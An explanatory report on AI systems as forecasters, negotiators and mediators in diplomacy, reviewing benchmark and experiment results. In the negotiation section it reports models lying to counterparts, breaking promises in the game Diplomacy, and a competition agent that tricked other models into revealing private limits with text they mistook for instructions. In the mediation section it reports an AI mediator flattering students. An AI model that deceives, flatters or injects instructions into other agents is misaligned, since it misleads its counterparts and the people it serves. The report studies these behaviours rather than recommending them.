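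The Forecasting Research Institute announced a little sooner, in July 2026, that several systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, although its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that used only dataset questions.

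### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes the parity claim. It would lose customers if AI could do the same work for a few dollars, but outsiders can check several of its objections.

One concerns the human side of the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare the two. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people forecast each question, working alone and under time pressure. The company normally assigns at least 16, who can work in teams and update their forecasts as news comes in. The institute accepts that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Metaculus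 avoids the problem because its professionals answer new questions every season. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from July 2026, cited those professionals as leading "by a large margin", but their lead in the two seasons of 2026 was about one point and then a quarter of a point.

The company also suspects that AI systems copy market forecasts. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market's price for an event, its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI relied on market trackers and matched the market, and the superforecasters did better than both.

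This would matter in diplomacy, where there is usually no price to copy because nobody runs a liquid market on questions such as whether a foreign minister will drop a demand in closed talks. Some developers can point to results that copying would not explain. One start-up founder told Alexander that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believed the founders he met, but people whose systems lost money had less reason to introduce themselves.

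Good Judgment's most relevant complaint is that the questions differ from those its clients ask, which concern novel geopolitical situations with little data. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says language models have not equalled its forecasters in its client work, though it calls the sample small.

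The institute replies that market questions often do need judgement about one-off events, and that AI now ranks above the superforecasters' median on those questions too. De Neufville, who had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete on political questions, goes further and now thinks judgement matters less than he supposed. He argues that people often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long, whereas an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. To answer one question, the forecasting agent of Preseen, a company he works with, read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board. He has a commercial interest on the other side of the argument, but he acknowledges that the agents are sometimes overconfident and miss connections a person would make.

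His argument is convincing where a long public record exists and nobody has had time to read it. This is true of many diplomatic questions, such as whether a parliament will ratify an agreement or a government will join a sanctions regime. His argument is less convincing for events without precedent, which people also struggle to predict. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

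### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A good prediction can change what a state should do. In the territory example, A demanded 90 because it believed there was a 60 percent chance that war would cost B 30, in which case B would give way. If that chance is *r*, the demand is worth 50 + 40*r* to A, compared with a certain 70 from asking for less, so A should demand 90 only if *r* is above 0.5. A forecaster that had studied B's past conduct and put *r* at 0.4 would have removed A's reason to risk war. B has reason to hide its costs from a forecaster too, however.

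To coordinate what two governments do, an AI must be able to work out what its own proposals would cause. A system can be excellent at predicting events without being able to do this.

Suppose governments face 100 similar disputes, with relations getting worse in 50 and stable in the other 50. They impose sanctions in 40 of the worsening disputes and 10 of the stable ones. The sanctions work, cutting the chance of an armed clash from 60 to 50 percent where relations are worsening and from 20 to 10 percent where they are stable. On average, the 50 sanctioned disputes then produce 21 clashes, and the other 50 produce 14.

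| Forecast | Question | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Will there be a clash? | 35% |
| Conditional | Will there be a clash if we learn that a government has imposed sanctions? | 42% (28% if we learn that it has not) |
| Causal | Would there be a clash if a government imposed sanctions regardless of how relations stood? | 30% (40% if it held back regardless) |

All of these numbers are correct, but a minister who took the conditional forecast as advice would conclude that sanctions raise the risk of a clash by 14 points, when they lower it by 10. Sanctions and clashes occur together because governments impose sanctions when a clash is already more likely.

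One remedy is to add the missing circumstance to the question, in this case whether relations are worsening. If the chance of a clash in disputes where they are is 50 percent with sanctions and 60 percent without, sanctions lower the risk in those disputes by 10 percentage points. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is essentially a combination of many such conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company already tries something like this, though Alexander knew of no study of how well it works.

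The method is weak in foreign policy because it corrects only for circumstances the forecaster knows about, and governments often act on secret intelligence. If a cabinet imposes sanctions because it has seen satellite pictures of troops moving, a forecaster without the pictures will blame the sanctions for what follows.

Forecasting also requires deciding which questions to ask. De Neufville points out that the probability of a single outcome is of little use to decision makers, who need to know what would make it more or less likely and to explore many alternatives. AI reduces the effort each extra question takes. But Good Judgment reports that in its trials AI systems wrote questions with ambiguous criteria, assumed data that did not exist and missed the political context. Even if its forecasts are accurate, an AI planner will not recommend a proposal if it never generates a question about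 it.

Several companies, including Preseen, already offer conditional forecasts, but there is much less evidence that these work than there is for plain forecasts. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse, apparently because they partly misunderstood what a conditional was. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions, but they would not guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. Results from a new benchmark experiment were due within a few months.

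### Replaying a world to see what would have happened

Causal forecasts are hard to grade because the alternative never happens. If a government imposes sanctions, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), published in November by researchers at the institute, gets round this problem by using simulated worlds that can be run again. The idea predates today's language models. In 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, proposed grading counterfactual forecasts with computer-played games of *Civilization*, in which players build empires, sign treaties and fight wars.

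Lee and colleagues used Freeciv, a free clone of that game. Five computer-run civilisations played eight games to turn 60. The researchers saved each game and continued it from there 1,000 times, to turn 210, with different random numbers. If two civilisations were at war on turn 150 in 300 of those runs, the true chance of that war, *q*, was 30 percent, so the researchers could measure the error (*f* − *q*)² directly. Twenty-four language models each read a text report on the first 60 turns and gave probabilities for wars, alliances, conquests and other events.

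They did poorly even on plain questions. Where the true chance lay between 5 and 95 percent, the best model's average squared error was 0.103, a typical miss of about 32 percentage points. Using the average frequency of the same kind of event in the other games did better, with an error of 0.074, a typical miss of 27 points. The models also exaggerated the chance of rare events, so a foreign ministry that relied on them would spend much of its time preparing for unlikely events such as coups. Events with an average chance of 2 percent got average forecasts of between 13 and 34 percent, depending on the model.

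The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the base rates came from thousands of replays they had no access to. A real ministry has no replays either, but both it and the models can draw on centuries of diplomatic history.

For the conditional test, Lee and colleagues revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that two civilisations had gone to war, and asked the models for a new probability, using 400 pairs of fact and question. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, but sometimes too far and sometimes not far enough. On average, their errors were very slightly larger than if they had ignored the fact. They did worst when the link between fact and question was almost mechanical, for example when they learned that a civilisation had lost three cities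 and had to revise a forecast of its city count.

This is weaker evidence against conditional reasoning than it first appears, because most of the error was already in the opening forecast, before the models had to reason conditionally. Their average squared error after the news was 0.119, while a forecaster who knew each event's true probability beforehand and ignored the news would have scored 0.015. The models knew too little about how these games usually go for one extra fact to make up for it.

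These Freeciv questions were conditional, not causal. A civilisation that went to war by turn 90 may have been heading for trouble anyway, like the sanctioned governments. A replayable game lets a researcher load an old save, change exactly one thing and see what follows, as Alexander explains. Lee and colleagues made such changes, but in a model of an epidemic. They vaccinated 25, 50 or 90 percent of a simulated population of 5,000 on day 21 and asked how many people would catch the disease afterwards.

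The models handled this better. All 23 that answered every question beat a baseline that left out the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. But even though epidemics follow textbook equations, only 7 of 24 models beat a simple forecast from those equations when there was no vaccination. Forecasters have no such equations for how Russia would respond to a new inspection rule.

The models' poor scores are also partly due to the set-up. Lee and colleagues mostly ran them at their lowest reasoning settings, without searching for information or pooling estimates, which a system like Cassi's relies on. Stronger models that used these methods would probably do better, though general capability was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the Freeciv conditionals (a rank correlation of 0.38).

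Some of the failures also occur on real-world data. In long-range Freeciv forecasts, the models set their upper estimates too low. Outcomes exceeded those estimates in 56 percent of cases, when they should have done so in at most 25 percent. The models made the same mistake on historical records of measles in the United States, where outcomes exceeded the estimates in 82 percent of cases.

Freeciv doesn't show how a forecast can affect diplomacy once it becomes known, because its computer players never learn what anyone has forecast about them. A government that discovers its rival's AI expects it to back down has a reason to stand firm, which may make the forecast wrong.

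## Bargaining on behalf of one side

A government can learn from a forecast what its rival would probably accept, but a negotiator still has to get the rival to agree. In experiments, the best language models now bargain about as well as trained business students, and sometimes better. Those experiments involved property prices, job offers and board games, and no model faced professional diplomats in them.

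### One negotiation, step by step

Suppose countries A and B disagree over a fishing ground and a gas field, and A sends an AI negotiator to settle both disputes. A's government first gives the AI a mandate stating what the government wants. Many experiments express such mandates in points. Here the whole fishing ground is worth 80 points to A and the whole gas field is worth 20. A expects 40 points if there is no deal, so the AI must refuse anything worth less than that. B values the fishing ground at 30 points and the gas field at 70, and also expects 40 without a deal, but A doesn't know any of this.

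| Deal | Points for A | Points for B | Joint gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country takes half of both | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| A takes the fishing ground, B the gas field | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| A takes the fishing ground and 40% of the gas field | 88 | 42 | 50 |

Each country does much better by taking what it values more than by halving both, though halving looks fair. Negotiation researchers call the joint gain the pie, and they distinguish creating value, which enlarges it, from claiming value, which means taking a larger slice. When a single territory is at stake, as in Fearon's bargaining range, the pie is fixed and a negotiator can only claim value.

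To find the better deal, the AI has to estimate what B wants and the least it would accept. It can study B's public statements, and it can also test B with two offers that are worth the same to A. One gives A three-quarters of the fishing ground and no gas, and the other gives A half of the fishing ground and all the gas. Each is worth 60 points to A, but B would get 77.5 points from the first and only 15 from the second. If B chooses the first, that shows it cares more about gas, relative to fish, than A does.

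The AI might then open by asking for the whole fishing ground and 40 percent of the gas field. If B refuses, the AI should concede gas before fish, because A loses only 2 points for each tenth of the gas field it gives up, while B gains 7. B has reason to hide how much it wants the gas, because if A knew B's values and limit, A could hold out for its opening demand, which leaves B only 2 points better off than no deal. Once B accepts an offer, the AI checks the text against its mandate, and a person with authority decides whether to sign.

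An AI that negotiates over several issues has more discretion than one negotiating over a single territory, because it also chooses which interests to sacrifice. It will sacrifice the wrong ones if its mandate is wrong or incomplete. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each and then traded belongings on their behalf. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

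### Models against people

The best evidence that models can out-bargain people comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which had students finishing an MBA negotiation course at an elite American business school negotiate with OpenAI's GPT-5 by written message. In one exercise, the students were selling a property and GPT-5 was buying it. Across 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 percent of the gains from the deal.

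The other exercise was more like the dispute over fish and gas. It concerned a job offer with seven issues, and the two sides had different priorities. The students had been coached in this kind of bargaining just beforehand. In 40 completed deals, they took 53.8 percent of the pie, a lead small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.27).

GPT-5 may have done better than the property sellers partly because it was always the buyer. In the job exercise, it also had help from a program that tracked the student's apparent priorities and planned each round. But the students had just spent a semester learning to negotiate, which is probably more training than most officials who bargain for governments in technical committees have had.

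For international coordination, the total value of a deal matters more than who gets the larger share. In a similar job exercise, 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4 percent of the highest possible total on average, while pairs of GPT-5 achieved 96.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0 percent alone and 90.3 percent with the planning program. Two governments that both used a system like GPT-5 might therefore find trades that their diplomats would miss. However, the AI pairs were copies of the same model, and rival governments may well use different ones.

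Zhu and colleagues also found that the models lied, at rates of about 11 percent for Grok 4 and 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue, perhaps because arguments for a price rest on claims that the other side can't check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23 percent in exercises with several issues and 50 percent in those about price alone. An experiment ends with the deal, so a successful lie has no later consequences, whereas a foreign ministry would have to face the same counterparts again.

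Earlier models could match people's results while bargaining quite differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, a Google DeepMind study, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips for real money in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them, but not what most chips were worth to the others. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both, and the statistical program reached 74 to 80 percent across the three versions of the game.

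The program estimated the other side's limits as a negotiator does, but systematically. It first treated every value between 10 cents and a dollar as equally likely. If a player refused 50 cents for a blue chip, the program inferred that the chip was worth at least 50 cents to that player and discarded the lower values. This works if people accept every offer that benefits them, but a diplomat who refused a good offer to look tough would cause the program to overestimate their limit.

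GPT-4o got its results by often offering more chips than it asked for, sometimes five for one. The other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People mostly offered one for one. A negotiator that gives away so much would be easy to exploit, but Qian and colleagues never put people and models in the same group, so their study does not show how GPT-4o would do against a stubborn human.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that models made extreme offers whatever their bargaining position. Models negotiated the sale of a house for which the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Pairs of people typically settled at $230,000. Models playing the buyer typically opened at $225,000, and models playing the seller often revealed their own limit despite instructions not to. When the researchers varied how good each side's alternatives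 were and how urgently it needed a deal, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak.

An extreme opening can be good tactics, but a negotiator that ignores leverage will push too hard when its position is weak and ask for too little when it is strong. Shah and colleagues concluded that better models do not negotiate better, but their evidence is thin because they tested only four models, all small ones from OpenAI. In PieArena, a newer model overcame at least one basic weakness. GPT-4.1 scored 5.4 percent on calculation accuracy, while GPT-5 scored 99.6 percent.

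*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also found that more capable models create more value, in supply-chain bargaining where each side had private information. The models agreed 98.9 percent of the time but took almost three rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. With the loss from delay included, the models kept 66 percent of the possible value, compared with 96 percent for the ideal bargainers. In diplomacy, too, a high rate of agreement can hide losses from delay, since a ceasefire that both sides could have signed in March is worth less in June.

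Better results may not persuade people to let an AI negotiate for them. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites an experiment in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they did better when an AI negotiated for them. Governments' preference for AI assistants over AI negotiators is therefore weak evidence that assistants get better deals.

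### When both sides send an AI

If two governments sent AI negotiators, the instructions they wrote could matter a great deal. MIT researchers tested how much instructions matter in a competition, first reported in the preprint *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent over a chair, a tenancy and a job. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations. The final paper, published in the journal PNAS in June 2026, covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

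The researchers used another model to rate how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals. In the tenancy and job negotiations, which had several issues, they also earned more points and created more joint value. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more but created less joint value. Warmth therefore helped mainly because it made a deal more likely.

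One agent had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, and its opponents routinely walked away. Another had instructions to build rapport as a therapist would and then use everything it learned to get the best possible deal. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it. This comparison doesn't prove that warmth caused the success, because participants chose their own instructions and the ruthless instructions may have been worse in other ways.

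Vaccaro likened the result to Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980, in which computer programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and "nice" strategies won. The comparison is loose because Axelrod's programs met the same opponent many times, so opponents could return niceness, while the MIT agents bargained in single encounters. Diplomats meet repeatedly, which could make warmth more valuable to them, but they could also acquire a reputation for giving in.

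The overall winner's instructions required the model to prepare in writing before each negotiation. It analysed its role, ranked the issues, set a walk-away point and considered what the other side might want. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it. Many newer models reason at length without such instructions, so this advantage may now be smaller.

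The agent that claimed the most value tricked its opponents into revealing private information about what they would accept. Its messages contained text that the other models mistook for instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues explain that the agent did not win overall because opponents rated it among the worst 4 percent of agents to deal with.

A government that wanted to learn a rival's secret limit might not care about such ratings. Newer models may be harder to trick, but an intelligence service would also try harder than a competition entrant. A ministry could protect its limit by keeping it from the AI, but the AI would then have to consult someone before every serious concession, which would remove much of the reason for using it.

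In Anthropic's experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Claude agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and nobody approved them before they became final. The company also ran parallel markets for comparison, in which some employees had the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference after the company adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

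The employees with the weaker model did not notice. They rated their deals as just as fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. A small diplomatic mission that hopes AI will make it more independent could likewise lose a little in every negotiation if its model is weaker than its counterpart's, and still be satisfied with the results. The loss would be harder to see in a treaty than in a bicycle sale, because nobody can repeat the treaty negotiation with a different model.

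### From a board game to real trade disputes

Researchers have long used the board game Diplomacy to study negotiation that more closely resembles world politics. Seven players, each running a European power, talk in private, then write down their moves and reveal them at the same time, and none of their promises are binding. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero reached human level at the game. It combined a small language model with a separate planning program and needed extensive training on games people had played. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis attributed Cicero's success mainly to strategy rather than conversational skill.

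Duffy and colleagues built software that lets almost any language model play Diplomacy without special training. It turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between the players. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. The score combined years survived, territory held and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2, the Chinese model Kimi K2 scored 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4. The game's software rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid.

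The researchers then banned messages and had o3 and Kimi K2 play again, and o3's lead grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1. With messages, o3 had kept good relations with the other players even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. That reluctance hurts a player in a game of conquest, but states that want to cooperate would welcome it. A high score in Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence that a model would be good at getting governments to act together.

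In a smaller test using the game, four models broke between 35 and 51 percent of their promises. They mostly kept promises to stay neutral, but broke most promises to support another player's move or join an attack. These figures are rough, because they come from only eight games per model, and another model identified the promises and judged whether they were kept. The rules also reward betrayal, since only one player can win outright, whereas a state has to live beside the same neighbours for decades.

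Promises do take effect in *TradeWar*, a simulation by Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) in which six invented countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets over five years. A deal between two countries can hurt a third. Suppose a country buys 50 percent of its cobalt from one supplier, 30 percent from another and 20 percent from a third, and then promises the third 40 percent. The other two split the remaining 60 percent, so their shares fall to 37.5 and 22.5 percent even though they took no part in the talks. A delivery can also fail because the exporter has promised more than it can produce.

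Agents running on GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt agreed to 75 percent of proposals but scored only 57.1 out of 100 on an index of economic health. An agent that learned from how its earlier deals had turned out agreed to 85 percent and scored 68.8. All five types of agent ranked in the same order on both measures, so the results only partly support Kong and colleagues' argument that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to the value of the deals. The learning agent's advantage grew with experience. Its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 rounds of the simulation, while a version that could not carry lessons over reached 65.2. Governments rarely get to repeat a negotiation 20 times, and Kong and colleagues say that their simulation does not model real diplomacy.

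*TradeVerse* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) collects 1,170 complaints that members of the World Trade Organization raised about one another's trade measures between 1995 and 2026. The average complaint came up at 5.9 meetings over two and a half years. One came up at 52 meetings, and the longest-running lasted 20 years.

The study tested six models with public weights, none of which bargained with anyone. In one task, the models had to name the government answering a complaint in meeting minutes that had all country names hidden. They got 81 to 93 percent right, but did 7 to 17 percentage points worse on governments outside a group of mostly Western countries. Memory may explain some of the high accuracy, since the minutes are public and may have been in the training data. The gap is still a concern for governments outside that group, because a model that knows less about them may also represent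 them less well.

Another task was to write the responding government's last statement, given everything said before it. The models wrote fluent, suitably diplomatic statements that shared little specific content with the real ones. Similarity to the real statement is a poor measure of bargaining skill, because a different statement could be better, but the mismatch does show how much the minutes leave out. In April 2023, China complained about Türkiye's extra tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, and Türkiye thanked China for its interest and said that the capitals were discussing the matter. By October, Türkiye was defending the tariffs as protection for an infant industry. A model that read only the first exchange would not know what officials in Ankara had decided in between.

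### What carries over to treaty talks

Treaty negotiators have no fixed list of moves. The New START negotiators, for example, had to invent rules such as counting each bomber as one warhead. In PieArena, a completed deal has to fit a set form, and in the DeepMind game players can only swap chips. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that models get better results under structured rules than in free conversation. Newer models could probably close this gap through skill alone, since inventing treaty rules takes knowledge of weapons, law and the other side's concerns. The Claude agents in Project Deal already found partners and agreed on terms without a set procedure, although the stakes were trivial.

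A skilled AI could also overcome much of the difficulty of long negotiations. Half of the complaints in TradeVerse have records of about 1,560 words or less, and leading models can read even the longest, at about 108,500 words, in one go. An AI would not forget what a delegation said eight years ago or lose its knowledge when an ambassador retires. But it would still need access to what officials said in private, and an old mandate can become useless if a new government abandons its predecessor's aims.

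A harder problem is that governments have no single score for ranking possible deals. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that PieArena assumes people can put points on every issue and add them up, while real people struggle to do this and refuse some trades, such as safety for money. A better model could help by interviewing ministers, pointing out contradictions in their answers and asking them to choose between sample deals, but it could not find out what a government wants if the government has not decided.

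The people an AI negotiator represents may also disagree among themselves. Suppose the 80 points for fish and 20 for gas are the view of A's fisheries ministry, and its energy ministry would reverse the numbers. A deal that gives A all the fish and no gas is then worth only 20 points to the energy ministry, less than no deal. A skilled AI could look for a package that everyone prefers to no deal, such as one that gives A the whole fishing ground and 30 percent of the gas field. That is worth 86 points to the fisheries ministry, 44 to the energy ministry and 49 to B.

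Whether the energy ministry should settle for 44 while the fisheries ministry gets 86 is a political choice, no matter how skilled the AI is. If the government leaves that choice to the AI, the AI is deciding whose interests count. The AI also has to rely on what people at home say they will accept, and they may bluff. Chancellor Schmidt hid his support for extra spending before the Bonn summit, and a future chancellor could hide the same thing from an AI.

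Most of these experiments also end once the parties reach a deal, but states can reopen or abandon theirs. A skilled negotiator can make this less tempting, for example by proposing that B renew A's fishing licences each year as long as A lets B use the gas field, so that a country that cheats soon loses something. This helps if the two countries stay about equally strong. If A will soon be able to seize both resources, the commitment problem remains, however skilled the negotiator is.

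More skilled negotiators could make private information a smaller or a larger obstacle. If only A improves its negotiator, A will probably get a larger share, which does little for coordination. If both countries improve theirs, they may find better trades, as the pairs of GPT-5 did. But B's AI would also become better at hiding how much B wants the gas, so A's AI would have more reason to doubt what it said. As long as each AI works for one side, neither has a good reason to reveal its limit to the other, though both might reveal it to a mediator they trusted.

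## Serving as a neutral third party

A mediator who learns both sides' limits can look for terms that both would accept. Once the two sides have a deal, a third party can check whether they keep it. In experiments, AI systems have found common ground among citizens and proposed compromises in a shopping dispute. There is no public record of two governments letting an AI system propose the terms of a treaty, and a government would have good reason to ask who built the system and who controls it.

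### Finding words that a group will accept

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help groups of citizens agree on a statement about a political question. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

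In a typical session, five people each spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model used these opinions to draft many candidate statements for the group. Another model, which DeepMind had trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each of the five would rank the statements, and the program used these predictions as votes in a simulated election. The participants then ranked a set of statements themselves, and each wrote a private critique of the winner. The models used the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group voted again. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

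The voting rule must keep nearly identical statements from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five people prefer a compromise to a hardline statement, and the model has written three versions of the compromise. If each person voted only for their favourite, each version might get one vote and the hardline statement would win with two. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that prevents this. One such rule, the Schulze method, compares every pair of statements.

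The participants never spoke to one another. Mediators call this caucus mediation, and diplomats do something similar when they shuttle between delegations that refuse to meet.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by picking one member at random from each of 75 groups, training them to write group statements and promising them a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were somewhat longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional.

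Agreement within groups also grew by about eight percentage points on average, measured as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. In one set of groups, the proportion that ended up unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not grow in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But views also converged when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so private mediation may have this effect whether a person or an AI does it.

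In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements, which rose to 36 percent after the critiques. In a later trial with 200 people representative of the British population, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. It did not shift on Brexit, probably because people had made up their minds long before.

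### Whether the process can be fair, and how far it can grow

A fair voting rule can still produce a skewed result. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later analysis by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), points out that the simulated election is only as fair as its predictions of how participants would rank each statement. These may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. The result also depends on the drafts, because nobody can vote for a compromise that the model never wrote. The paper suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and a government would probably insist on this.

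Large groups are harder to mediate. A current model can read a thousand opinions at once, but people would struggle to check that the resulting statement reflected them, and a system that seeks wide endorsement might write something too bland to be useful. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that language models under-represent minority views in summaries, and that the order of the contributions affects the result. A mediator could shuffle the order and repeat the process several times, but that would not remove a consistent bias against minority views.

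Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 groups of ten, find common ground within each group, and then look for it among groups of groups. People could inspect the statement at every stage. The UN's 193 members already do something like this through regional blocs. But working in stages can distort the result. If 25 states split into five groups of five and every stage followed its majority, a position held by only nine states could prevail, as long as three of the groups each contained three of those states.

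Some critics object to steering deliberation towards consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the argument that Habermas never wanted this, and adds that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. That matters in diplomacy because ambassadors have to explain to their governments why a text is worded as it is.

### From opinions to disputes

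In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) studied mediation in an angry dispute between an online buyer and seller. This is closer to a conflict than citizens trying to agree on a statement, who lose nothing if they fail and have usually done each other no harm. All 164 participants played the seller, and GPT-4o played a buyer who believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides disagreed about a refund, apologies and the bad reviews they had posted about each other. Some pairs had no mediator, some had a novice mediator recruited online, and some had GPT-5.

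GPT-5 suggested trade-offs at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the novice human mediators. For example, it might propose that the buyer return the jersey and pay for postage in exchange for a full refund. The novices tended to say that both sides would have to compromise, without saying how. Another model rated the sellers' negative emotion on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after GPT-5 spoke, and did not change significantly after a novice spoke. When the two sides had very different priorities, GPT-5 also seemed to help them create more total value than the novices did, though this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

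Mediation had no clear effect on whether the two sides settled. Someone walked away in 47 percent of the disputes with GPT-5, 54 percent of those with no mediator and 58 percent of those with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). In a war, whether the parties settle matters more than how pleasant the conversation was. The mediators could also see how many points each side had assigned to each issue, an advantage diplomats rarely have.

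An AI could try to discover such priorities by interviewing each side in advance. Human mediators do this too, but many skip it for lack of time. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for an argument with two fictional flatmates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Eighteen talked to professional mediators. The other 20 talked to a system that used GPT-4o in four separate roles: predicting the student's preferences, holding the conversation, checking each reply before it was sent, and writing a report for whoever would mediate the dispute.

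The students' trust in their mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The AI's error in estimating their preferences was 36 percent lower than the professionals'. But the AI flattered the students more, with affirmation in about 37 percent of its messages compared with 19 percent of the professionals'. Its students came away attaching slightly more importance to the disputed issues, while the professionals' students attached less. A mediator that tells every delegation its demands are reasonable would make agreement harder. In a follow-up study, instructions to challenge vague answers reduced the affirmation to 17 percent of messages, so this fault seems fairly easy to correct. The researchers measured how prepared the students felt, which may not predict what deals they would get.

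Models do worse on material that is closer to international conflict. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested whether models could tell when to intervene in conflicts between people from different cultures. The models picked the right moment less than a third of the time, because they relied on superficial patterns in where interventions usually occur in a conversation. A mediator who speaks too early can interrupt two sides that were about to agree.

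The Institute for Integrated Transitions, which works on peace processes, asked six AI systems for advice on real conflicts in Mexico, Sudan and Syria. The institute's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) gives their average score as 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier. ChatGPT scored highest, with 47.0. None reached the pass mark of 50, but the institute chose that mark and the ten criteria, so the rise in scores is more informative than the failure to pass.

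### When governments misstate what they want

The Habermas Machine has done well if four out of five citizens like a statement. But a treaty doesn't bind a state that refuses to join it, and if that state is one of the two at war, the other signatures won't end the war. An AI mediator for governments would therefore have to reject any draft that left an essential party worse off than having no deal, and hold its simulated election only among the remaining drafts. Delegates also have instructions from their governments, so the mediator couldn't rely on them to change their minds as readily as citizens, who can do so in 15 minutes.

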